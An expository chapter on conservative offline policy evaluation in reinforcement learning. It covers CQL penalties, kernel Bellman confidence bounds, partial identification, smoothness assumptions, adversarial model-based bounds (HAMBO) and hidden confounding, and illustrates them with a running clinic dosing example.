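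## How can a learned value function be made to err on the low side?

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the regressions of fitted Q evaluation, which lowers the estimated values of actions with little support in the data. Like fitted Q evaluation, it needs no importance weights. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues designed it mainly for learning policies in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but its evaluation step can also estimate the value of a fixed policy.

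### A penalty inside the regression

The simpler version of CQL, called the one-sided penalty here, adds a term to the squared error that each round of fitted Q evaluation minimizes, with $y$ again the target for a recorded step:

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the data, $\nu$ is an action distribution that the analyst chooses, and $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the analyst sets $\nu$ to $\pi$. The new term pushes down the values of that policy's actions, while the squared error keeps the values of recorded actions near their targets.

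The two-sided penalty also pushes up the values of the recorded actions:

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

When every state and action has its own separate value, this has an exact solution. Let $\hat\mu(a\mid s)$ be the share of the records in state $s$ that contain action $a$, and let $\bar y$ be their average target. With $\nu=\pi$, the terms that involve $Q(s,a)$ are

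$$\alpha\,(\pi-\hat\mu)\,Q+\tfrac12\,\hat\mu\,(Q-\bar y)^2,$$

up to a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha(\pi-\hat\mu)+\hat\mu(Q-\bar y)=0$, and therefore

$$Q(s,a)=\bar y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\mu(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

The one-sided penalty has the same solution without the −1. The ratio is an importance weight computed from the recorded shares. Importance weighting would multiply by this ratio at each step, but CQL subtracts it, so the deductions add up over several steps.

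The clinic makes only one decision, so the average target is the observed success rate. "Always B" has a ratio of 1/0.09 = 11.1, so with $\alpha=0.01$ its estimate is 0.67 − 0.01 × (11.1 − 1) = 0.57.

| Policy | True value | Observed rate | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Always B | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Always C | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
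| Always D | 0.10 | – | no minimum | no minimum |

Both penalties rank A, B and C correctly, although the estimate for B is still above its true value. There is no solution for D because no patient received it, so the squared error doesn't involve its value and the penalty can lower that value without limit. Kumar and colleagues suggest clipping the values to a fixed range. In the clinic, clipping at the lowest possible success rate would give D a value of 0.

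For a policy that mixes actions, the average deduction in a state is

$$\alpha\,\chi^2(s),\qquad \chi^2(s)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid s)^2}{\hat\mu(a\mid s)}-1 .$$

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) identifies this sum as the Pearson chi-square divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when the target policy matches the recorded shares and positive otherwise. In the clinic, it also equals the number of records divided by the effective sample size, minus 1. The policy that gives A to half the patients and C to the other half has an effective sample size of about 4, so its deduction is 0.01 × (100/4 − 1), or about 0.24.

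### When a model links the actions

Practical Q-functions share parameters across actions, so changing the prediction for an unseen action generally changes the others too. If the analyst applies the two-sided penalty to the clinic's straight line, lowering the prediction for D tilts the whole line and worsens its fit to the records on A, B and C. This limits how far the penalty lowers that prediction, so a minimum exists, but it depends heavily on $\alpha$.

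| Policy | True value | Line, no penalty | $\alpha=0.01$ | $\alpha=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Always C | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Always D | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.22 | −0.49 |

At $\alpha = 0.01$, the estimates for B, C and D are all still too high, and B ranks above A. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the order is right, but the estimate for D is an impossible success rate. In both cases the estimate for D comes from the assumption of a straight line and the choice of $\alpha$, because the observed outcomes don't determine it.

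### What the two theorems guarantee

Kumar and colleagues prove that the one-sided penalty can give a lower bound at every recorded state and for every action there. Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of records of action $a$ in state $s$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\hat Q(s,a)\le Q^\pi(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\left(\alpha\frac{\nu(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}-\frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s_t,a_t)}}\right)\right],$$

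where the average is over the courses of treatment that start with $a$ in $s$ and then follow the target policy. The first term in the inner brackets is the penalty at each step. The second is an allowance for sampling error, with a constant $c$ that depends on $\delta$, the range of the rewards, the discount factor and the randomness of the outcomes. If the penalty is at least as large as the allowance at every step, the estimate is a lower bound.

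The theorem for the two-sided penalty, with $\nu=\pi$, concerns only the policy's average value in each recorded state:

$$\hat V(s)\le V^\pi(s)-\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha\,\chi^2(s_t)-e(s_t)\Big)\right],$$

where $e(s_t)$ is again an allowance for sampling error. Individual actions can have values that are too high. When the clinic evaluates "always B", the ratio for A is 0, so the solution raises A's value from 0.60 to 0.61. This doesn't affect the estimate for a policy that never gives A.

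The two-sided bound is tighter because it does not needlessly subtract $\alpha$ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference adds up to $100\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the distribution of recorded actions is the only one under which action values can safely be raised, because using any other would increase the estimated value of some target policy.

The two theorems share several assumptions:

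- **Shared support.** The penalized actions must all appear in the data for the state in question. To simplify the proofs, Kumar and colleagues assume that every possible action does. This leaves out unseen actions, the case that motivates the method.
- **A large enough $\alpha$.** The penalty must outweigh the sampling error. With unlimited data any positive $\alpha$ is enough.
- **No approximation error.** The basic theorems assume a separate value for every state and action. For linear models there is a version that holds on average over the recorded states, but $\alpha$ must then also cancel any overestimate due to the model's poor fit. A version for neural networks assumes very small training steps and an approximately linear network. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

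The main statement of the two-sided theorem bases its sampling allowance on the number of records in each state, while the condition on $\alpha$ in the proof uses the number for each state and action. The second count is safer, because records from 100 patients at a clinic still provide little information about dose C if only one of them received it.

### Why the data cannot confirm that alpha is large enough

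In the clinic's records, the two-sided penalty gives a lower bound for "always C" if $\alpha$ is at least 0.0071, and for "always B" if $\alpha$ is at least 0.0165. Each threshold is the overestimate divided by $\chi^2$, so calculating it requires the true success rates, which are what the analyst is trying to estimate.

In small problems, an analyst who knows the range of the rewards can compute a worst-case $\alpha$, but policies close to the logging policy can require a very large one. If 58 of the 90 patients on A had recovered instead of 54, which takes only moderate luck, the observed rate would be 0.044 too high. Because $\chi^2$ is 0.11 for "always A", canceling this error would take an $\alpha$ of 0.4, which would also lower the estimate for "always B" by 4. For the logging policy itself, $\chi^2$ is zero, so no $\alpha$ lowers the estimate, which stays at the observed average of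 0.61, slightly above the true 0.588.

With a fitted model, the required $\alpha$ also depends on how badly the model fits the true backups, including those for poorly recorded actions. A low training error on the recorded steps doesn't guarantee a good fit to all of these backups, as Rawat's engine example showed.

For Atari games, Kumar and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 4 when they had 1% of a player's training history and at 1 when they had 10%. Using a larger $\alpha$ with less data is consistent with the theory, but these numbers don't come from the theorems. For robot control, they adjusted $\alpha$ during training, raising it whenever the gap between the highest values and those of recorded actions exceeded a budget of 10 for some tasks and 5 for others. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, such tuning is meant to make estimates conservative enough without making them "uselessly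 pessimistic". Researchers must then choose a budget instead of $\alpha$, and they can't confirm either choice from the data.

### Predicted and actual returns in 2020

When CQL learns a policy, the penalized distribution $\nu$ continually shifts toward the actions with the highest current values. The most common version replaces the average under $\nu$ with $\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$, a smooth form of the maximum.

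Kumar and colleagues tested this version on three datasets for the simulated Hopper robot, comparing it with the one-sided penalty and two other ways of limiting overestimation. One, an ensemble minimum, trains several Q-functions and uses the lowest of their values. The other, BEAR, is a policy-constraint method that keeps the learned policy close to the recorded actions but doesn't penalize the Q-function. The table gives the predicted value of each method's policy minus its actual return, so negative numbers are underestimates.

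| Method | Partly trained policy | Mixed policies | Partly trained and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, two-sided | −7.5 | −10.9 | −43.2 |
| CQL, one-sided | −157 | −22.9 | −151 |
| Lowest of 2 Q-functions | 26 trillion | 15 million | 3.7 million |
| Lowest of 10 | 1.1 trillion | 8,920 | 320,000 |
| Lowest of 20 | 885,000 | 2,470 | 24,050 |
| BEAR | 4.3 | 1,399 | 65.9 |

Only the two forms of CQL underestimated on all three datasets, and the form with the two-sided penalty did so by much less. The comparison covers one robot, and each method evaluated its own learned policy, so the differences reflect the policies as well as the estimators. Underestimating on average on three datasets also can't verify a bound that is supposed to hold with a stated probability.

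Like double Q-learning, taking the minimum of an ensemble works only if its members make different errors on unseen actions. Refitting the clinic's straight line to the same records, for example, would still give 0.93 for D. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists several offline algorithms that researchers have since built on more diverse ensembles. The minimum can also be too low, as it was for KL-Control on the Atari games.

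BEAR's results were mixed because constraining the policy leaves errors in the Q-function. In a further experiment with expert data, Kumar and colleagues compared the Q-value of each recorded action with the highest Q-value among randomly drawn actions. Under BEAR, the highest-valued random action scored above the recorded one, and the gap grew during training until the policy deteriorated. Under CQL, the recorded actions generally had the higher values.

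### Penalties that are too strong

The CQL penalty depends on how much the target policy differs from the logging policy, not directly on the amount of data. Suppose the clinic had 10,000 patients in the same proportions, with 900 receiving B. With $\alpha=0.01$, CQL would still lower the estimate for "always B" by 0.10, while the deduction from Hoeffding's inequality would shrink from 0.41 to 0.04. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides the penalty by the number of records of an action instead of by the action's share of the records, so the penalty disappears as data accumulate.

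*Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) demonstrates the problem with a fixed target policy whose actions the data fully covered, so ordinary backups were unlikely to go wrong. CQL nevertheless underestimated the values of actions the target policy took more often than the logging policy did, and overestimated the values of others. Both errors grew with $\alpha$, as the exact solution implies. The paper's method penalizes only states where the data cover the policy's actions poorly.

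Zhang and colleagues had earlier proposed a method that penalizes the value only for the amount by which $\chi^2$ exceeds a threshold. This gives a tighter bound for policies far from the logging policy. For policies with $\chi^2$ below the threshold, however, nothing offsets sampling error, so the estimate is not a lower bound in the statistical sense.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation* reduces the need for a penalty by changing the backups. Its targets use several consecutive recorded rewards before relying on an estimated value, and a parameter $\lambda$ controls the weight of the recorded part. On the Walker2d robot, CQL's scores changed sharply as $\alpha$ varied between 0.1 and 5, while the new method's changed less. Over 15 datasets for simulated walking and running robots, the new method's policies averaged 83 and CQL's averaged 67, on a scale where a random policy scores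 about 0 and an expert about 100.

These scores measure how well the learned policies performed, not how accurate the value estimates were. The method has a drawback for evaluation because its lower bound applies to a mixture that follows the logging policy with probability $\lambda$ and the target policy otherwise. In the clinic, an equal mixture of "always D" and the logging policy is worth 0.34. A lower bound of 0.30 would be valid for this mixture but three times the value of "always D".

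*UNIQ* (2026) objects that CQL applies one $\alpha$ to every state, regardless of how many records it has. It cites work by Bai and colleagues in which the ideal deduction is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. By this rule, the deduction for C, with one patient, should be about 9.5 times that for A, with 90. The one-sided penalty makes it 90 times as large, and the two-sided penalty almost 900 times. *UNIQ* instead adjusts conservatism state by state, applying more where data are sparse. The paper also describes CQL with the two-sided penalty as a lower bound for every recorded state and action, but Kumar and colleagues prove this only for the one-sided penalty.

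Methods that estimate the whole distribution of returns face a similar criticism. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that CODAC, an earlier method of this kind, uses a penalty that lowers all quantiles uniformly, for good and bad outcomes alike.

CQL doesn't always produce low values in practice. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compared the average logged return, −1.36, with several algorithms' estimates at the start of an interaction. CQL's estimates were the closest but still higher. This doesn't show that they were too high, because the logged return measures the logging policy, and the learned policy may have been better. For the same reason, closeness to the logged average is weak evidence of accuracy.

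### Penalizing states instead of actions

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the penalty to the values of states that the records rarely contain. Let $d_{\mathcal D}(s)$ be the share of state $s$ in the data and $d(s)$ its share in a distribution that the analyst wants to penalize, such as the states the target policy would reach. With a separate value for each state, every update becomes

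$$\hat V_{k+1}(s)=\big(\text{backup of }\hat V_k\big)(s)-\alpha\left(\frac{d(s)}{d_{\mathcal D}(s)}-1\right).$$

Suppose 80% of the clinic's returning patients are stable and 20% are worse, but the target policy would make the two conditions equally common. With $\alpha=0.1$, each update lowers the value of the worse condition by 0.1 × (0.5/0.2 − 1) = 0.15 and raises the value of the stable condition by about 0.04. The average value over the target policy's patients falls by 0.06, while the average over the recorded patients doesn't change.

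Chen and colleagues prove that the estimated average value under $d$ is a lower bound on the true average if $\alpha$ is large enough and the data contain all the penalized states. CQL's guarantee applies to each recorded state separately, which is stronger but can require larger deductions. Chen and colleagues guarantee less for the average under the data's own distribution of states, where the estimate can exceed the truth by at most a sampling error, which a larger $\alpha$ doesn't remove.

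In their algorithm, a learned model predicts which states the current policy would reach one step after a recorded state, and the penalty lowers the values of those states. Limiting the model to one step keeps its errors from accumulating. In the 15-dataset comparison above, the resulting policies averaged 75, between CQL and the method based on Peng's Q(λ).

A penalty on states doesn't protect against unseen actions in familiar states. The clinic's first visit has only one state, so $d(s)/d_{\mathcal D}(s)$ is 1 and the penalty is zero. An analyst who used the straight line would still get 0.93 for "always D". Chen and colleagues deal with this by keeping the learned policy close to the recorded actions. That isn't possible when someone else has chosen the policy to be evaluated.

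### The lowest value that fits the data

The remaining approach considers every Q-function compatible with the records and takes the lowest value any of them gives the policy, rather than lowering a single estimate. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a bound that holds with a stated probability and doesn't require the logging probabilities.

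They first need a measure of how well a Q-function fits. For each recorded step, let

$$R_i(Q)=r_i+\gamma\,Q(s_i',\pi)-Q(s_i,a_i)$$

be the difference between the two sides of the recursion. Averaging the squares of these differences would be misleading, because even the true Q-function doesn't predict individual outcomes. If dose B has a true success rate of 0.50, every patient on B differs from the prediction by 0.5 in one direction or the other, and the average square is 0.25 however many patients there are. Feng and colleagues instead multiply the differences for pairs of records:

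$$\hat L(Q)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_i(Q)\,K_{ij}\,R_j(Q),$$

where $K_{ij}$ is large for pairs with similar states and actions and close to zero for others. For the true Q-function, the positive and negative products cancel as data accumulate. A Q-function that is consistently too high for some recorded action keeps a positive $\hat L$.

The bound then takes four steps:

1. Choose a class of Q-functions that contains the true one.
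2. Use an inequality of Hoeffding's type to find a limit that $\hat L$ for the true Q-function stays below with high probability.
3. Keep every Q-function in the class whose $\hat L$ is below the limit.
4. Report the lowest policy value among those that remain. The highest gives an upper bound.

If the true Q-function is in the class and is within the limit, the policy's value can't be below the lowest value given by any function within the limit, apart from a small error from sampling the starting states. When the class consists of weighted sums of features with a cap on the size of the weights, a standard optimization program can find this lowest value without checking each function.

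With its one-sided penalty, CQL also seeks a Q-function with low values and a good fit. In CQL, $\alpha$ sets the tradeoff between the two, whereas Feng and colleagues set a statistical limit on how poor the fit can be and minimize the value within that limit. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) draws the same distinction between a penalty and a set of plausible functions. Its guarantee for a form of CQL still requires a model class that contains the optimal Q-function and satisfies Bellman completeness.

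Feng and colleagues tested their bounds on two simulated control tasks, using 20 recorded episodes of 50 or 100 steps and averaging over 50 trials. The intervals contained the true value and narrowed as the data grew. They hardly changed when the logging policy became more or less random. The method can also check a Q-function from another source and, if its $\hat L$ is above the limit, compute the smallest correction that brings $\hat L$ within the limit.

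The general formula for the limit is very conservative in small samples. For the clinic's 100 patients and a 95% probability, it gives a limit of 1.6. Since $\hat L$ can't exceed 1 for any set of success rates, every guess falls within the limit, and the interval is 0 to 1 for all four doses. Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to the patients on A, gave a lower bound of 0.47.

The choice of class matters even more. Feng and colleagues report that using fewer features tightens the interval but raises the risk that the class doesn't contain the true Q-function. If the clinic allows a separate success rate for each dose, no amount of data on A, B and C narrows the interval for D, but it does narrow if the clinic allows only straight lines. With enough patients, every line that passes would predict a success rate of roughly 0.3 for D, and the interval would exclude the true rate of 0.10.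 More data on C would eventually rule out every straight line, but until then the analyst would see a narrow interval with no sign that it was wrong.

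## What can be concluded about actions that were never taken?

Suppose the clinic's analyst knows that dose A's success rate is 0.60 and wants the value of a policy that gives A to half the patients and dose D to the other half. No patient received D, so without further assumptions its success rate can be anything from 0 to 1. The policy's value then lies between 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80. The true value, 0.35, is within this range.

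A million more patients treated under the same logging policy would not narrow this range, because none of them would receive D. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that even perfect knowledge of how the data arise would determine the policy's value only to within a range. Ranges based only on the limits of the outcome scale are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. Importance weighting also gives 0.30 for this policy, because it counts D's reward as zero.

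Some methods make no assumption about the distribution of outcomes but still need coverage. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) constructs an interval that contains the total reward of a new case with a stated probability, whatever the distribution of rewards. The guarantee requires that anything that could happen under the target policy could also happen under the logging policy, so it doesn't apply to a target policy that gives D.

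### What an added assumption buys

Suppose the analyst assumes that the success rates of neighboring doses differ by at most 0.1. D is three steps from A, so its rate must be between 0.30 and 0.90, and the policy's value must be between 0.45 and 0.75. This range is 40% narrower than before, but it no longer contains the true value of 0.35. The table compares this assumption with others, again using only A's rate.

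| Assumption | Success rate of D | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| Rates differ by at most 0.2 per step | 0 to 1 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| Rates differ by at most 0.1 per step | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| Success never falls as the dose rises | 0.60 to 1 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| The fitted straight line is right | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Truth | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The limit of 0.2 is correct but doesn't narrow the range at all. The three assumptions that do narrow it are all false.

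Only one patient received C, so the clinic's records don't contradict the limit of 0.1. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, about 100 would have received C, and their success rate of about 0.30 would be roughly two standard errors below what the limit allows. If the analyst then switched to a limit of 0.2 and used C's rate as well, D's success rate would have to be between 0.10 and 0.50 and the policy's between 0.35 and 0.55, with the true values at the edge of those ranges. With more records, the analyst can therefore discover that a limit is too strict for the recorded doses, but can't detect a sudden drop between C and D.

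The assumption that outcomes move in one direction with the dose is often more plausible for drugs than in the clinic. Manski (2023) writes in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* that the large trials behind drug approvals typically compare a single dose with a placebo or an existing therapy. He assumes that a patient who stays free of disease on a low dose would also do so on a higher one, and that a patient who has side effects on a low dose would also have them on a higher one.

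Suppose that in a trial, 40% of patients without the drug stay free of disease and 5% have side effects, while on the full dose 70% stay free of disease and 30% have side effects. On half the dose, 40% to 70% would stay free of disease and 5% to 30% would have side effects. If a side effect cancels the benefit of avoiding the disease, half the dose is worth between 0.10 and 0.65, compared with 0.35 for no drug and 0.40 for the full dose. Half the dose could therefore be the best of the three or the worst. For double the dose, the trial gives only minimums for both rates, and the range widens to −0.30 to 0.70. Manski warns that fitting a specific dose-response curve, which would replace these ranges with single numbers, is useful only if the curve is known to be correct.

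Higbee (2022), in *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, applies similar reasoning to an experiment in rural Kenya that offered households a connection to the electrical grid at one of four prices, from 0 to 35 thousand shillings. He considers 11 other prices within that range. If 40% of households bought at 15 thousand and 20% at 25 thousand, then assuming only that demand falls as the price rises, the share at 20 thousand would be between 20% and 40%. Higbee also assumes that each further increase deters fewer households than the one before, which would lower the upper limit to 30%. He notes that a rule based on the worst case will never choose a new treatment unless it is certain to beat the tested ones, so such a rule would not choose half the dose in the drug example.

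### Smoothness across patients

Logging policies often give an action to some kinds of patients and never to others. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) split the target policy's value into two parts. One part comes from patient-action combinations that the logging policy produces, and ordinary importance weighting can estimate it. For the other part, they assume that similar patients have similar average outcomes under the same action. The average outcomes may differ by at most $L\,d(x,x')$, where $L$ is a constant and $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two patients' characteristics.

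If the reward model $\hat r$ is accurate where the data have coverage, the true average reward $\bar r(x,a)$ of an unrecorded combination satisfies

$$\max_{j}\big[\hat r(x_j,a)-L\,d(x,x_j)\big]\;\le\;\bar r(x,a)\;\le\;\min_{j}\big[\hat r(x_j,a)+L\,d(x,x_j)\big],$$

where $j$ runs over the patients to whom the logging policy might have given action $a$. Suppose the clinic gave B only to patients up to the age of 60, that B's success rate at 60 was 0.50, and that $L$ is 0.01 per year. At 75, the rate must then be between 0.35 and 0.65. The formula can't help with D, which nobody of any age received. For D, the analyst needs an assumption that links doses, such as the limits above.

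Khan and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, no method can give a narrower range, even with unlimited data. For a range estimated from finite data, they prove only that the probability of containing the true value, within a small tolerance, approaches 1 as the data grow, so its lower end is not a statistical lower bound. Convergence is also slow. With eight patient characteristics, halving the squared error in the estimated lower end takes about 32 times as much data.

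The method was tested on a decision problem built from a yeast classification dataset with eight characteristics. The logging policy never chose a class to which its model gave a probability below 5%, but the target policy sometimes did. The table shows how often, over 10,000 repetitions, the range contained the true value, with a tolerance of 0.01.

| Limit $L$ | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
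|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No smoothness assumption | 75% | 96% | 99% |

Even the range without a smoothness assumption failed to contain the true value a quarter of the time with 1,000 records, because it doesn't account for sampling error in the part of the value that the data cover. The collapse at $L=2$ occurred because, with 10,000 records, the fitted outcomes usually changed faster than the limit allowed, so no valid range existed. With 5,000 records, however, they had satisfied the same limit in 99.5% of the samples.

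A second experiment used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, when the site chose featured articles at random. Khan and colleagues kept only the 10,086 visits consistent with a more selective logging policy, then evaluated policies that showed some users articles the selective policy would not have shown them. The direct method overestimated these policies' click rates. With $L=1$, the smoothness ranges were 74% to 92% narrower than the assumption-free ones. At larger values of $L$, the smoothness ranges consistently overlapped the 95% confidence intervals from the full random data.

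The fastest change in outcomes among the recorded patients gives a minimum for $L$, but outcomes may change faster where there are no records. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the standard the policy has to meet and working out how smooth the outcomes must be to guarantee it, rather than fixing $L$ in advance. One of the Yahoo policies, for example, was sure to reach a 4.5% click rate only if $L$ was at most 0.5. To guarantee that the half-A, half-D policy is worth at least 0.45, the analyst would have to argue on medical grounds that success rates change by no more than 0.1 per dose.

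### An adversary inside a learned model

When patients return for several visits, an unseen action may also lead to unseen states. Penalized Q-functions handle this by lowering the estimated values. In *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation*, Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2023) instead learn a model of how states change and look for the worst course of events that is still plausible under the model.

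They define the task formally. Given a dataset, a target policy $\pi$ and a permitted error probability $\delta$, conservative offline policy evaluation means finding the largest number $b$ for which

$$\Pr\big(b\le V(\pi)\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The word "largest" matters, because an absurdly low number would otherwise always qualify.

Their method, HAMBO, assumes that the next state is $f(s,a)$ plus random noise, where $f$ is unknown. A statistical model fitted to the records supplies a prediction $m(s,a)$ and an error bar $\beta\,\sigma(s,a)$, which should be wide where records are scarce. For simplicity, the paper treats the reward function as known. The evaluation then has three steps:

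1. Simulate the target policy from a starting state. At every step, the policy picks an action and an adversary picks the next state from anywhere within the error bars, after which the simulation adds the usual noise.
2. Train the adversary by reinforcement learning to make the policy's total reward as low as possible.
3. Report the average total reward under the trained adversary.

Suppose the clinic recorded a severity score and a patient starts at 5. The model predicts that A lowers the score by 1 per visit, with an error bar of 0.2, and that D lowers it by 2, with an error bar of 3 because nobody received D. After two visits, the predicted scores are 3 under A and 1 under D, so D looks better. If the adversary picks the worst change within each error bar, the score falls to 4.2 and then 3.4 under A, but rises to 6 and then 7 under D.

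The result is a valid lower bound if the model is calibrated. This means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|m_j(s,a)-f_j(s,a)|\le\beta\,\sigma_j(s,a)$$

for every state, every action and every component $j$ of the state. The proof is short. If the true next state (before noise) is always within the error bars, then one option open to the adversary is to reproduce reality exactly. Its worst case can't be better than that, so the estimate can't exceed the true value.

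This argument does not refer to coverage or the logging probabilities, but its calibration assumption is still an assumption about unseen actions, because it requires correct error bars even for states and actions that appear in no record. Rothfuss and colleagues prove that this assumption holds for Gaussian processes, a type of model with built-in error bars, but only if the true $f$ belongs to a chosen class of functions and has limited complexity within it. This condition plays the same role as a limit on how fast outcomes change.

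In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes use an adversarial model of this general kind to learn policies instead of evaluating them.

### How far below the truth the estimate can fall

If the dynamics, rewards, error bars and policy all change smoothly, Rothfuss and colleagues can also limit how loose the estimate $\tilde V$ is. In simplified form, for an episode of $T$ steps,

$$V(\pi)-\tilde V(\pi)\;\le\;c\,T^{2}\,G^{\,T-1}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\lVert\sigma(s,a)\rVert\big].$$

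The last factor is the average width of the error bars over the states and actions that the target policy would produce. The constant $c$ depends on $\beta$ and on how sharply rewards change. The factor $G$ is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly a small change in one state affects the next, and on how quickly the error bars widen as the state changes. If $G$ is 1.5, going from 10 steps to 20 makes the limit about 230 times as large. The growth is exponential because a small change at one step shifts every later state and may move the patient to states with wider error bars. Requiring more confidence increases $\beta$ and loosens the estimate further.

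The estimate converges to the true value if the average error bar shrinks fast enough as records accumulate. For Gaussian processes with certain smooth functions, Rothfuss and colleagues prove convergence when episodes are independent and the logging policy covers every state and action that the target policy would produce. For common choices of model, the gap between the estimate and the true value then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Without coverage, the estimate can remain valid but need not converge. For example, 0.30 is a correct lower limit for the value of the half-A, half-D policy, but more records from the same logging policy will never raise it to 0.35.

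### Tests on simulated robots

Rothfuss and colleagues first demonstrate the method on a simple navigation task, in which an agent has to cross a plane while avoiding a circular danger zone. The data came from a policy that stayed well clear of the circle, but the target policy took a shorter route that passed just inside it. With 50 records, the path the model ordinarily predicted stayed outside the circle, so the target policy looked safe. The adversary steered the predicted path into the danger zone, correctly showing that the policy was unsafe.

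They then used neural networks to evaluate policies on three standard simulated tasks, the pendulum, the Hopper robot and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. Mediocre policies generated the data, and the policy being evaluated was usually one of the best from the same training run. The baselines used the same kind of neural-network model without an adversary. One treated the model's uncertainty as extra random noise, and two picked a network at random from a set, one at every step and the other once per episode.

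Across five runs per setting, the conservative estimates never exceeded the true value, while the baselines often did, especially on Hopper. The conservative estimates generally moved closer to the true value as the data grew from 10,000 records to a million for the pendulum and Hopper, and up to 4 million for HalfCheetah. With longer episodes they fell further below it, though by much less than the exponential limit would suggest. For the pendulum at 400 steps, two of the three conservative versions gave values too low to be useful.

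Five runs are too few to verify a 95% guarantee, because a method that fails a fifth of the time would still pass all five about a third of the time. Success in every setting makes such a high failure rate unlikely, but the settings share tasks and methods, so they are not independent tests. The comparison also leaves out other conservative estimators, such as the importance-weighting bounds of Thomas and colleagues. It therefore shows that the adversary prevents overestimation, but not that HAMBO gives the tightest bounds available.

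### Error bars from neural networks

Gaussian processes become impractical with large datasets and many state variables, which is why Rothfuss and colleagues turn to a set of neural networks whose disagreement serves as the error bar. They give the adversary three different degrees of freedom:

- **Anywhere within the error bars.** The adversary can pick next states that no single network predicts. This gave the tightest bounds for the pendulum.
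- **One network per step.** The adversary chooses which network predicts the next state and can switch at every step.
- **One network per episode.** The adversary must keep the same network throughout, so the estimate is simply the lowest value that any network gives the policy. This is never lower than the estimate with switching, and it gave the tightest bounds for Hopper and HalfCheetah.

None of these versions has been proven to be calibrated, so the researchers hold back part of the data and multiply the model's predicted spread by the factor that best matches it to the errors on the held-back records. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee calibration in the formal sense.

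The held-back records come from the same logging policy, so they can't show whether the error bars are right for actions that policy never took. If the clinic held back a fifth of its records, it would have about 18 patients on A, two on B or C and none on D. A factor that gives the right error bars for A may be far too small for D. If every network extrapolates to D in the same way, their disagreement is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives an error bar of zero.

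### When the records omit the reason for the choice

Missing information can mislead an analyst even about actions that appear thousands of times. Hidden confounding occurs when something absent from the records influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose half of a second clinic's patients are hardy and half are frail, which the doctors can see but don't record. The doctors give dose B to 80% of the hardy patients and 20% of the frail ones, and everyone else gets dose A.

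| Dose | Success if hardy | Success if frail | True rate for all patients | Rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A is better for both kinds of patients, but B looks better in the records because mostly hardy patients received it. With 10,000 patients, half of them on each dose, Hoeffding's inequality would typically give "always B" a 95% lower bound of about 0.60, although its true value is 0.50. More data would raise the bound toward 0.62. Importance weighting doesn't help, because the recorded probability of receiving B is 50% for every patient. HAMBO has the same weakness in sequential problems. Its model would include the better prospects of hardy patients in the effect of the dose, and its error bars could narrow around the wrong prediction.

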